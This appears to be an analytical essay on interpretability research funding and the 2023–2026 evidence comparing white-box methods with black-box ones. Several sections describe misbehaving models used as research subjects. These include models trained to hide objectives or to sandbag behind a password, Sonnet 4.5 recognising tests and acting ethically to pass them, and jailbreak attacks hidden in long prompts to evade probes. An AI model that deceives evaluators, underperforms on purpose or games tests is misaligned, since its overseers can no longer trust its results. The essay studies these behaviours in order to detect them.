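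The same compilation puts the ratio of attention to funding for interpretability at about 37. That is much too high, because the compilation counts only $1.04 million of interpretability grants, less than half of the EleutherAI grant. The five named grants from 2023 onwards (EleutherAI, FAR.AI, Leap Labs, Geiger's group and Stanford) come to about $4.4 million, assuming the Leap Labs grant is from that period. Using that figure would cut the ratio to about 9. There is still a gap between papers and grants, but much of the research behind those papers didn't depend on safety grants.

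### Where the belief in an outsized share holds

The belief that interpretability took an outsized share of grants is probably wrong. On the database figures, it received at most about a third of Open Philanthropy's technical funding in 2024, and probably far less. Even generous estimates for 2025 are below 15%. A full reading of the database could raise these figures, but it would have to uncover tens of millions of dollars to make interpretability the main use of safety grants. Evaluations fit that description much better in 2024.

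The belief is partly right when measured by number of researchers. About a fifth of technical safety researchers worked on interpretability, which is a large share for one speciality. The share had been higher among newcomers, with interpretability making up 44% of scholars' research at MATS in the winter of 2023–24.

Interpretability's share of researchers is larger than its share of grants, mostly because of companies. Anthropic and Goodfire together employ 69 of the 122 people in the interpretability category. Without those two companies, interpretability's share of the remaining researchers falls to 10%, fairly close to the broader estimates for grants. At $600,000 per person, an earlier estimate of what safety staff cost Anthropic, the company's 40 interpretability staff would cost $24 million a year, more than five times the named grants from all three years combined.

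Interpretability received a minority of the venture capital for AI safety start-ups, at least until 2026. The compilation lists about $268 million raised by five such companies, of which Goodfire raised $50 million, or 19%. The other four mostly sell security for AI systems. The total excludes Goodfire's $150 million round in February 2026, which would increase its share considerably unless the others have also raised more since.

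Grant-makers therefore had less control over the field's size than their prominence suggests. If every philanthropy had stopped funding interpretability in 2025, more than half of the people in that category would still have had an employer able to pay them.

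## What evidence of safety payoff existed, and when

Funders and companies were paying for interpretability well before anyone had tested it carefully against cheaper methods. Most of the careful tests date from 2025 or later. They produced results of three kinds, which mean different things for safety:

- Understanding: researchers learned something about what a model computes.
- Laboratory comparison: researchers ran a white-box method against a baseline on a task they had set up, and it won or lost.
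- Changed decision: a company trained or deployed a model differently because of a white-box method.

A changed decision counts as a safety payoff only if the company would have done worse with black-box methods, and understanding alone does not count.

### Features without tests, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 Anthropic researchers published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a language model. Over the following year researchers scaled the method to production models, and Anthropic found the feature it used to make a chatbot fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge. According to *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team by April 2024 were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on the autoencoders.

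Researchers mostly measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations and how few features it used at a time. Improving one usually worsens the other. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reported a better trade-off than earlier methods had achieved. But nobody knew how small the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful. Nanda later wrote that in the six months after the Anthropic paper, his team learned little about whether the method could make any activation readable. He thought the team would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had measured success on practical tasks.

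*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists three practical tests from 2024, in which researchers used features to remove bias from a classifier, to find misaligned features in a model that predicts human preferences, and to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text). The paper notes that each study looked at a single example and that some had stronger baselines than others. Surprisingly few failures had been published, but that was not very reassuring because so few people had run comparisons with baselines.

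When OpenAI chose its fast-grant winners in early 2024 and Goodfire raised its first $7 million that August, grant-makers and investors could see that models contained many recognisable concepts. But they had almost no evidence that finding those concepts helped anyone control or monitor a model better than simpler methods did.

### Prompting against steering

In January 2025 Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether researchers could make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. They took 500 concepts from published lists of sparse autoencoder features for Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model, and used versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept (*c*), followed the user's instruction (*i*) and read fluently (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

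score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a chatbot that talks fluently about a bridge but ignores the question would score zero. An answer that expresses the concept fully and reads well but only partly follows the instruction scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5.

| Method | What it does | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction written by another model | 0.894 |
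| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Trains a small set of extra weights on examples | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new steering method | Learns a direction in the activations from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of a matching feature | 0.165 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the sparse autoencoder. Its score was also much higher on the larger model, while the autoencoder's hardly changed.

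Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a passage. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random passage containing the concept higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. An ordinary linear probe got 0.940, a prompted model 0.929, and a baseline that just counted words 0.914. The sparse autoencoder got only 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the best feature raised the autoencoder's detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score.

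Some of the sparse autoencoders' failures in the test may have come from bad labels, because an automatic process named their features and tended to describe individual words instead of broader ideas. The models were also small, and few of the tasks had much to do with safety. The scores do not measure one weakness of prompting, which is that a hostile user can try to get the model to ignore the prompt.

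Open Philanthropy helped pay for *AxBench* and its unwelcome result. Two of the paper's authors, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, are among the few researchers in the grant records with grants named for interpretability. *AxBench* came out before the April deadline of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which required steering projects to compete with prompting.

### Google DeepMind cuts back on sparse autoencoders

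A month later, Kantamneni and colleagues published their own test of sparse autoencoders. They trained probes on autoencoder features and compared them with ordinary probes on the activations, across many datasets. They included situations where they expected features to help, such as scarce data or wrong labels, but ordinary probes still did better on average. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say promising results initially "tricked" them, and that the gains disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

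Google DeepMind's team had been running a similar test, which it published in about March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. They expected a probe that used only a few features to work better on unfamiliar requests, because it would have less room to learn irrelevant patterns, so they trained the probes on one collection of requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on others. Some test prompts only looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful question in capital letters.

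The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on 3,850 unfamiliar examples. A probe with a single feature could not fit the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

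Sparse autoencoders did help reveal misleading clues in the data. One feature seemed to separate harmful from harmless requests but actually detected question marks, since only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the comparison. That probably helped the linear probe, so the result understates what the autoencoders contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found such clues with simpler methods.

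Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research's linear probes also outperformed probes built on sparse autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour. This is useful if you have already decided to build a white-box lie detector. But both methods rely on activations, so a funder can't use the comparison to judge whether either would beat a second model that reads the transcript.

The Google DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. It said its own result would not have been enough to justify this, but *AxBench*, Kantamneni and colleagues' paper and poor results at making models forget information supported the same conclusion. The team argued that if the method were a big step forward, convincing cases where it beat a baseline should have been easier to find. It kept the autoencoders as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and speculated that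 the field had over-invested in them.

One major employer of interpretability researchers moved effort in response to evidence. But Goodfire, whose first product was built around the features that sparse autoencoders find, raised $50 million in April 2025.

### A hidden objective, found by three teams out of four

Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025 came closer to the problem of hidden deception. Researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then to conceal that objective. Four teams tried to identify the objective, though not all of them had access to the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Nanda counts the discovery of a hidden goal among the real successes of sparse autoencoders.

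The study showed that auditors could sometimes uncover an objective that a model was hiding. It's less clear how much access to the model's internals helped, because there were only four teams, and skill or luck could have mattered as much. The study also introduced a good black-box technique, in which an auditor asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may then reveal information it was trained to hide when answering as an assistant.

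Every team also investigated the same misaligned model, so the game could not measure false positives. The same people could not repeat the game once they knew the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers avoided this repetition problem by having AI agents investigate the model, which made later comparisons much easier to run.

By October, white-box methods had succeeded more clearly at a related task. Julian Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and infer what the new training data was about. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent was significantly more accurate than prompting baselines. They also warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of the model. A bad tendency that emerges gradually during ordinary training may be much harder to find this way.

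### A model that recognised its tests

In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic could therefore infer very little from the perfect score about how the model would behave elsewhere.

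Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a steering vector for recognising a test. Subtracting it from the model's activations raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. Nanda thinks the obvious black-box alternative, writing tests so realistic that the model can't tell they are tests, is very difficult, at least in the long run.

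The 8% is an imprecise measure of how the model would behave in use. Steering only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate could be higher. But changing the activations might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

This matters for Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, because a good test result can mislead readers if the model detected that it was being tested. Anthropic used the steering experiment in its pre-release audit, so a white-box method helped with a real safety assessment. But Nanda presents the case as a repaired test and does not claim that it led Anthropic to retrain the model or delay its release, so it falls just short of showing a changed decision.

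### The pragmatic turn

Nanda used the Sonnet case to explain a larger change at Google DeepMind, where his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. He discussed the change in a talk on 1 December 2025, the day after he published two posts about it. In September, the interviewer Robert Wiblin had already summarised Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

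The reasons were partly technical. The errors in sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. When researchers switched off one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made it hard to tell what the first part had been doing. Models increasingly worked through long chains of reasoning and used outside tools, so there was more to explain than a single pass through the network. Newer models had also begun to behave in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising tests or cheating on tasks.

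The team now starts with a specific safety goal and picks a task on current models that would show progress towards it. It first tries prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develops more complicated methods only if these fail. When researchers explore out of curiosity, they aim to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that could confirm what they think they've found. If they can't find one, they move on.

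Nanda's team regards ambitious work as one bet among several and wants to judge it by what people can do with it. A commenter on Nanda's post objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have listed the applications of mechanics before he had worked out the theory. This is a fair objection to demanding a practical plan from every basic researcher. But the team also accepts tests of a theory's predictions, which a researcher could run even if a correct theory had no apparent use.

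### When the auditors face innocent models

The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI ran a much harsher auditing game, reported in December 2025 in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues). The auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Such a model could hide a dangerous skill from its developer.

A red team trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team, which had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. The blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception.

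The blue team judged one of five models correctly. It missed one of the two that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and wrongly flagged all three that weren't. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly, which is below the 2.5 that coin flips would average.

The probes were still the most promising part of the first round. They indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, whereas the red team had defeated transcript reading by training the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. But the probes also responded to unusual behavior in models that were not sandbagging, and the investigators could not tell which detections to trust. Taylor and colleagues concluded that probes were significantly more effective than black-box methods here, but not reliable enough to establish whether a model was sandbagging.

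Ordinary training worked best. When the blue team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the relevant test, the model recovered its full performance. The training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for proving it. The researchers recommended that developers do this training as a precaution. Developers need to be able to change the model's weights to do it, but they don't need to understand what the weights do.

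Two sandbagging models and one blue team are not enough to estimate how often any method works. The red team had also trained the sandbagging in directly, and a model that developed it without such training might be easier or harder to catch. But the game exposed a weakness in the earlier evidence. A method that finds a hidden objective in a model known to have one may not be much use if it also gives false positives on models that have none.

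### Probes in Gemini

In January 2026, Google DeepMind provided the clearest example of interpretability research changing a deployment decision. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect users asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since put probes based on this research into public versions of Gemini.

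Long prompts were the main obstacle. The simplest probe gives each of the *n* tokens in a prompt a score and takes the average:

score = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ

where *xⱼ* is the activation at token *j* and *w* is the direction the probe has learned. Suppose an attacker hides a 50-token request in 900,000 tokens of harmless code (50 is an invented number). The request then makes up less than 0.01% of the average, and the harmless text swamps it. In the tests, the simple probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The researchers replaced the overall average with weighted averages over ten-token windows and used the highest one, so a short harmful passage could trigger the alarm wherever it was.

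The table compares the researchers' chosen probe with a baseline in which another Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given the prompt and classified it as an attack or not.

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
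| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare and false alarms annoy many innocent users. By this measure, the probe was slightly worse than Flash, and no other probe in the main results beat Flash. The paper nevertheless claims in one place that its probes perform better than language models. Its statement elsewhere that the best probes are "comparable" fits its figures better.

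The probe was also more than 10,000 times cheaper, which makes it worth combining the two. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, go to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either method alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The saving is certain, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure that accuracy improved.

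This is probably the best evidence of a safety payoff from white-box methods, mainly because the probe uses little enough compute to check every prompt. However, the probe protects against misuse by people, and it was trained on prompts that experts had labelled as attacks. Nobody has reliable labels for the different problem of catching a model that is hiding its own goals. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

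The payoff also owes little to the most ambitious part of the field. But several of the people who built the system Google DeepMind deployed, including Nanda and Conmy, had spent years on mechanistic interpretability. They had noticed how well linear probes worked while trying to make sparse autoencoders beat them. The older research may have contributed skills and an alternative to probes that was tried and dropped, even if Google DeepMind did not deploy its main product.

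### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues published the largest comparison of white-box and black-box auditing so far. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using either examples of it or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 56 models.

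An AI agent investigated each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent ran 16 times per model with each set of tools, so every percentage in the table is an average over 896 runs.

| What the agent had, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| A helper model that gets the target to continue raw text | 58.0% |
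| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that chooses the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

No white-box tool did as well overall as the three helper models, which use only inputs and outputs. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse on average with white-box tools than with chat alone.

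Honesty steering did harm because steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent then followed those leads. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 by showing features related to AI governance, but the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

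This result is not conclusive about white-box auditing. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and it sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For example, when features about programming contests appeared in a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might get more from the same tools. The researchers also needed several rounds of filtering to make the white-box results short enough for the agent to use.

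The test may also have made every method look better than it is, because the agent had ten guesses with no penalty for nine wrong ones, and every model had something to find. In the institute's sandbagging game, false accusations were a large part of the problem. On the hardest quarter of the models in *AuditBench*, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so black-box tools helped little there either.

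Investors closed Goodfire's $150 million round that same month, and Schmidt Sciences had opened its interpretability pilot by March. By then funders had decent evidence that probes could be useful monitors. The evidence for steering was mixed. It had performed poorly in *AxBench* and *AuditBench*, but Anthropic had found one valuable use for it. Schmidt Sciences' rule that projects must beat black-box baselines was well timed, because white-box auditing tools had just done worse in the latest comparison.

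### From May to October 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, published in May, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defended sparse autoencoders. Using a better way of choosing and labelling features, they steered almost as well as the LoRA baseline on *AxBench*, which suggests that bad labels had indeed caused much of the earlier failure. But LoRA originally scored 0.615 against prompting's 0.894, so matching it would still leave a large gap. The new process also needs labelled examples, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

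Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal test, also from 2026, remains the clearest laboratory evidence for the argument from hidden deception, but Anthropic made the most ambitious new claims. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for the concepts a model is ready to put into words, including ones it never mentions. Anthropic presented the paper to the public on 6 July in *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

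Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes later. At each layer ℓ they compute the average effect on the final layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here *h_ℓ(t)* is the activation at token *t*, and *h_final(t′)* is the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging removes what is specific to one conversation and leaves the model's general tendency to say certain words. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the step the model normally uses to choose its next word. The result is a ranked list of words the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

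On Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during some safety tests, apparently because the model had recognised them as tests. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes revealed malicious tendencies that it otherwise concealed. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another that tended to write malicious code.

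These vivid examples fit the earlier steering result on the same model, but they are mainly evidence of understanding. The researchers already knew what was wrong with the two trained models, and an auditor who did not know would have to pick out "secretly" from thousands of other readings. The lens also works with single tokens, so it can miss ideas that take several words, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the model's layers. A fair test would give the lens to blinded auditors alongside a strong black-box method, and would include models with nothing wrong with them.

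The paper also describes a new training method, in which researchers taught a model to state ethical principles whenever it was interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour then improved measurably even without interruptions, and mostly reverted when the researchers removed the new representations. This could eventually change how companies train their models, but the paper reports an experiment, not a change to a released product.

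In October *AgentDecept* showed that AUROC can be a misleading way to report such results. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but missed most cases under a strict limit on false alarms. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be practical. A combined detector that also targeted concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% of cases at a 2% false alarm rate.

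The probe in *AgentDecept* also had no access to the internals of the misbehaving model. The researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and applied the probe to that model's activations. This is a sensible way to study a closed model, but the probe could detect only what left a trace in Gemini's words or actions.

### The results by date and kind

| Date | Result | Kind | Outcome |
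|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Sparse autoencoders on production models | Understanding | Many recognisable features, few tests of their use |
| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues: steering | Laboratory comparison | Lost to prompting, 0.165 to 0.894 for sparse autoencoders |
| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues: detecting concepts | Laboratory comparison | Linear probe narrowly beat prompting, 0.940 to 0.929 |
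| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues: probes on features | Laboratory comparison | Lost to ordinary probes; both are white-box |
| Early 2025 | Apollo Research: detecting deception | Laboratory comparison | Linear probes beat sparse autoencoders; both are white-box |
| About March 2025 | Smith and colleagues: detecting harmful requests | Laboratory comparison | Sparse autoencoders lost to linear probes, and the team changed its research priorities |
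| March 2025 | Anthropic's auditing game | Laboratory comparison | Three of four teams found the objective; the value of internal access is unclear |
| October 2025 | Minder and colleagues: inferring fine-tuning data | Laboratory comparison | Beat prompting on narrowly trained models |
| Late 2025 | Steering Sonnet 4.5 | Understanding, used in an audit before release | Measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% |
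| December 2025 | Taylor and colleagues: sandbagging | Laboratory comparison | Probes beat black-box methods but raised false alarms; ordinary training worked best |
| January 2026 | Kramár and colleagues: misuse of Gemini | Changed decision | Google DeepMind deployed probes; probe and model together had the lowest error |
| February 2026 | Sheshadri and colleagues: 56 models | Laboratory comparison | White-box tools lost to the best black-box tools |
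| 2026 | Hollinsworth and colleagues: hidden goals | Laboratory comparison | Probe won where transcripts could not identify the liar |
| May 2026 | Jørgensen and Hansen: steering again | Laboratory comparison | Sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA |
| July 2026 | Gurnee and colleagues: the Jacobian lens | Understanding | Revealed unspoken recognition of tests |
| October 2026 | *AgentDecept*: deceptive agents | Laboratory comparison | High AUROC, but few cases caught at a strict false alarm rate |

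## Why funders and policymakers favoured interpretability

Funders who paid for interpretability before anyone had tested it carefully may have made a sensible bet on research that needed time to show results, or they may have liked the subject for reasons that had little to do with safety. Both can be partly true, but the two explanations imply different reactions to bad results.

### Paying before there is proof

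The main reason to fund interpretability early is that a deceptive model might leave no evidence in its outputs. In April 2025 Amodei conceded that nobody had found solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in realistic situations. He attributed this to researchers' inability to catch a model "red-handed" while it thinks about doing so. He sympathised both with people persuaded by the theoretical arguments for these risks and with people who found them laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that would settle the matter.

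Schmidt Sciences gave a similar reason in 2026, when it wrote that white-box monitoring would be especially valuable where people find it hard to check whether an output is true.

If an interpretability tool finds no deceptive thoughts in a model, the model may be honest or the tool may have missed them. A funder who already believes deceptive models are a danger could therefore treat any result, whether or not the tool finds deception, as a reason to fund a better tool. Testing the tools on models with known hidden goals reduces this problem, but few such tests existed before 2025.

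In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy also expected many safety techniques for early transformative AI to fail on systems far more capable than people, because those techniques rely on an AI being unable to outsmart its overseers completely. People trust nuclear power plants and rockets because engineers have tested theories of how they work, and Open Philanthropy wanted a comparable basis for trusting AI.

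It said that basic research often takes years or even decades to produce useful techniques, but that the work might still produce them in time if dangerous systems took many years to arrive or society chose to slow down. If neither happened, it said, AI assistants might speed up the research.

Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, interpretability would be three to nine years too late for the first such systems. Anthropic had a nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

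Amodei used the gap to argue for putting more people and money into the field immediately. A sceptic could use the same dates to argue for methods that work sooner. Which argument is stronger depends on how much faster the research would go with more money, which Amodei did not estimate.

A funder can also accept a lot of failures if one success would be valuable enough. Suppose it backs 20 projects at $500,000 each, and each has a 5% chance of producing a tool worth $50 million (all invented numbers). It spends $10 million and can expect

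20 × 0.05 × $50 million = $50 million

in benefits, although about 19 of the projects will fail. There is also a 36% chance that all 20 fail, so even a complete run of failures would not show that the funder had been foolish.

This calculation can justify any research with a large enough potential benefit. A funder who prefers interpretability to, say, control research needs some reason to think it has a better chance of success or a larger potential benefit. Christiano offered one in 2021, in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. Many different proposals for training safe AI relied on interpretability, whether to find cases where a model would behave badly, to keep deceptive intentions from developing or to learn what a model knows. He didn't know which proposals would work, but a tool that several of them need is more likely to be useful than any one of them.

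### The critics and the best replies

Funders could have read strong objections to interpretability before the fast grants. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He mainly argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. For example, if Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a model, he thought it was far more likely to have done so through ordinary prompting than through interpretability alone.

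Segerie also disputed the argument that interpretability could reveal hidden deception, using a point made by Evan Hubinger, one of the regrantors who gave Timaeus its first funding. A model might behave well around its overseers because that is generally a good way to gain influence, before it has any plan to betray them. Someone inspecting its internals would find no such plan.

Segerie doubted that a complete list of a model's features would help much. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. Abilities such as hacking come from many harmless parts working together.

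He preferred to keep models reasoning in plain language that people can monitor. This would work if the first human-level systems had to do most of their complicated thinking in text. He put the chance of something like that at about 60%, while the researcher who proposed the idea put it at 20%.

Hubinger replied in the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that Segerie had quoted only half of his view. He thought detecting deception with interpretability was very hard, but that detecting it with other methods was even harder. A model would not have to write its deception down in a form anyone could recognise. He also expected that evaluators would need interpretability to build good safety tests.

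The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the broadest defence, arguing that nobody can list the uses of a breakthrough in advance. A commenter on Nanda's post later illustrated this with Newton. Segerie objected that the same reasoning would support any research at all. His objection seems right about the size of a budget, because Ngo's argument is a good reason to fund some basic work without a practical plan but doesn't help funders decide how much. Ngo agreed that Segerie's figures for junior researchers suggested people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

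*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, another reply to Segerie, argues that a general critic like him has to show that the research would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures, whereas a defender only needs some plausible ways for it to help. This is a decent answer to the claim that interpretability is useless, but it doesn't address Segerie's concern that the same researchers might do more good elsewhere.

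Segerie later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect and that he now saw more promise in the field. His main reasons were sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, a way of reading and altering patterns of activity across many neurons. Since sparse autoencoders did badly in most of the 2025 comparisons, his original post may have been more accurate than he later thought.

Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box audits and co-authored Sharkey and colleagues' review of open problems, made a narrower criticism. Segerie quotes his view that engineers should not grade different kinds of solution "on different curves". Segerie gives the example of a 2023 paper in which researchers defeated the safety training of leading chatbots without interpreting the models' internals, and suspects that the safety community would have been extremely excited if interpretability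 researchers had done this by studying the internals.

Casper's principle is hard to dispute when researchers claim that a method is useful. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences later wrote a similar principle into their terms.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* offers perhaps the best reply, which is that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then compete with methods that do not require it. Only research that beats those methods survives, and it may not be the research that produced the most understanding. This is a reasonable warning for a funder of basic science, but it is little help to one that wants safer models soon, because understanding alone does not make models safer.

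Orgad, Barez and colleagues take a middle position in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They accept that concern about the field's lack of practical impact is growing, but think the field mainly lacks good criteria for judging research, not new methods. They would judge a finding by whether it helps people make concrete decisions outside interpretability research. Google DeepMind's Gemini probes would do very well on that test, unlike a catalogue of features that nobody used.

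In May 2025 the magazine AI Frontiers published a harsher essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, by Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. They argue that the goal of mechanistic interpretability is close to impossible. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, but people can only work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model. A summary also leaves out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

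Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but the components did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

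Some critics call the returns on interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and want the field's track record to determine how much attention it gets. They think the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers" had too much influence.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's list groups together methods with different purposes. Saliency maps don't try to reverse-engineer a network's computations, so their failure is weak evidence about research that does. Representation engineering, the essay's preferred alternative, which Hendrycks helped develop, also requires access to activations. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore arguing for one kind of interpretability over another. A simple method of the general kind they prefer also did badly in *AxBench*, scoring far below prompting.

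The point about compression doesn't apply to monitoring either, because a probe can flag a request for help with a cyberattack without anyone having explained the whole model. However, this defends probes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott were mainly criticising reverse-engineering, which has produced fewer results.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts answers a milder kind of sceptic, who might reasonably prefer to improve models first and leave deeper theories for later. Potts thinks such a person should still hope somebody else is working on the theories first. He has an interest in the matter as a grantee, but he also co-wrote *AxBench*, which reported unfavourable results for some interpretability methods.

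### Why people liked the subject

Segerie thought the best argument for interpretability was that it attracts people. He used it in his own classes because it made AI research engaging. He compared it to a "honeypot" for junior researchers, but admitted that he had steered too many students into it. An undated notice for a discussion event that borrowed the title *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* adds that the work is easy to teach, mathematically appealing, and suitable for ordinary scientific journals and conferences.

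Segerie supported this with figures from 2023. Fourteen of the 16 final projects on that June's ARENA course were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, a safety organisation, drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. ARENA's organiser replied that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants had spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers. The people they had met may therefore partly explain why so many chose interpretability.

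The claim that the work is easy to publish also needs qualification. Amodei complained that mechanistic interpretability sometimes meets "substantial cultural resistance" in universities. He had heard that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected a popular workshop on the subject on what seemed to be a pretext.

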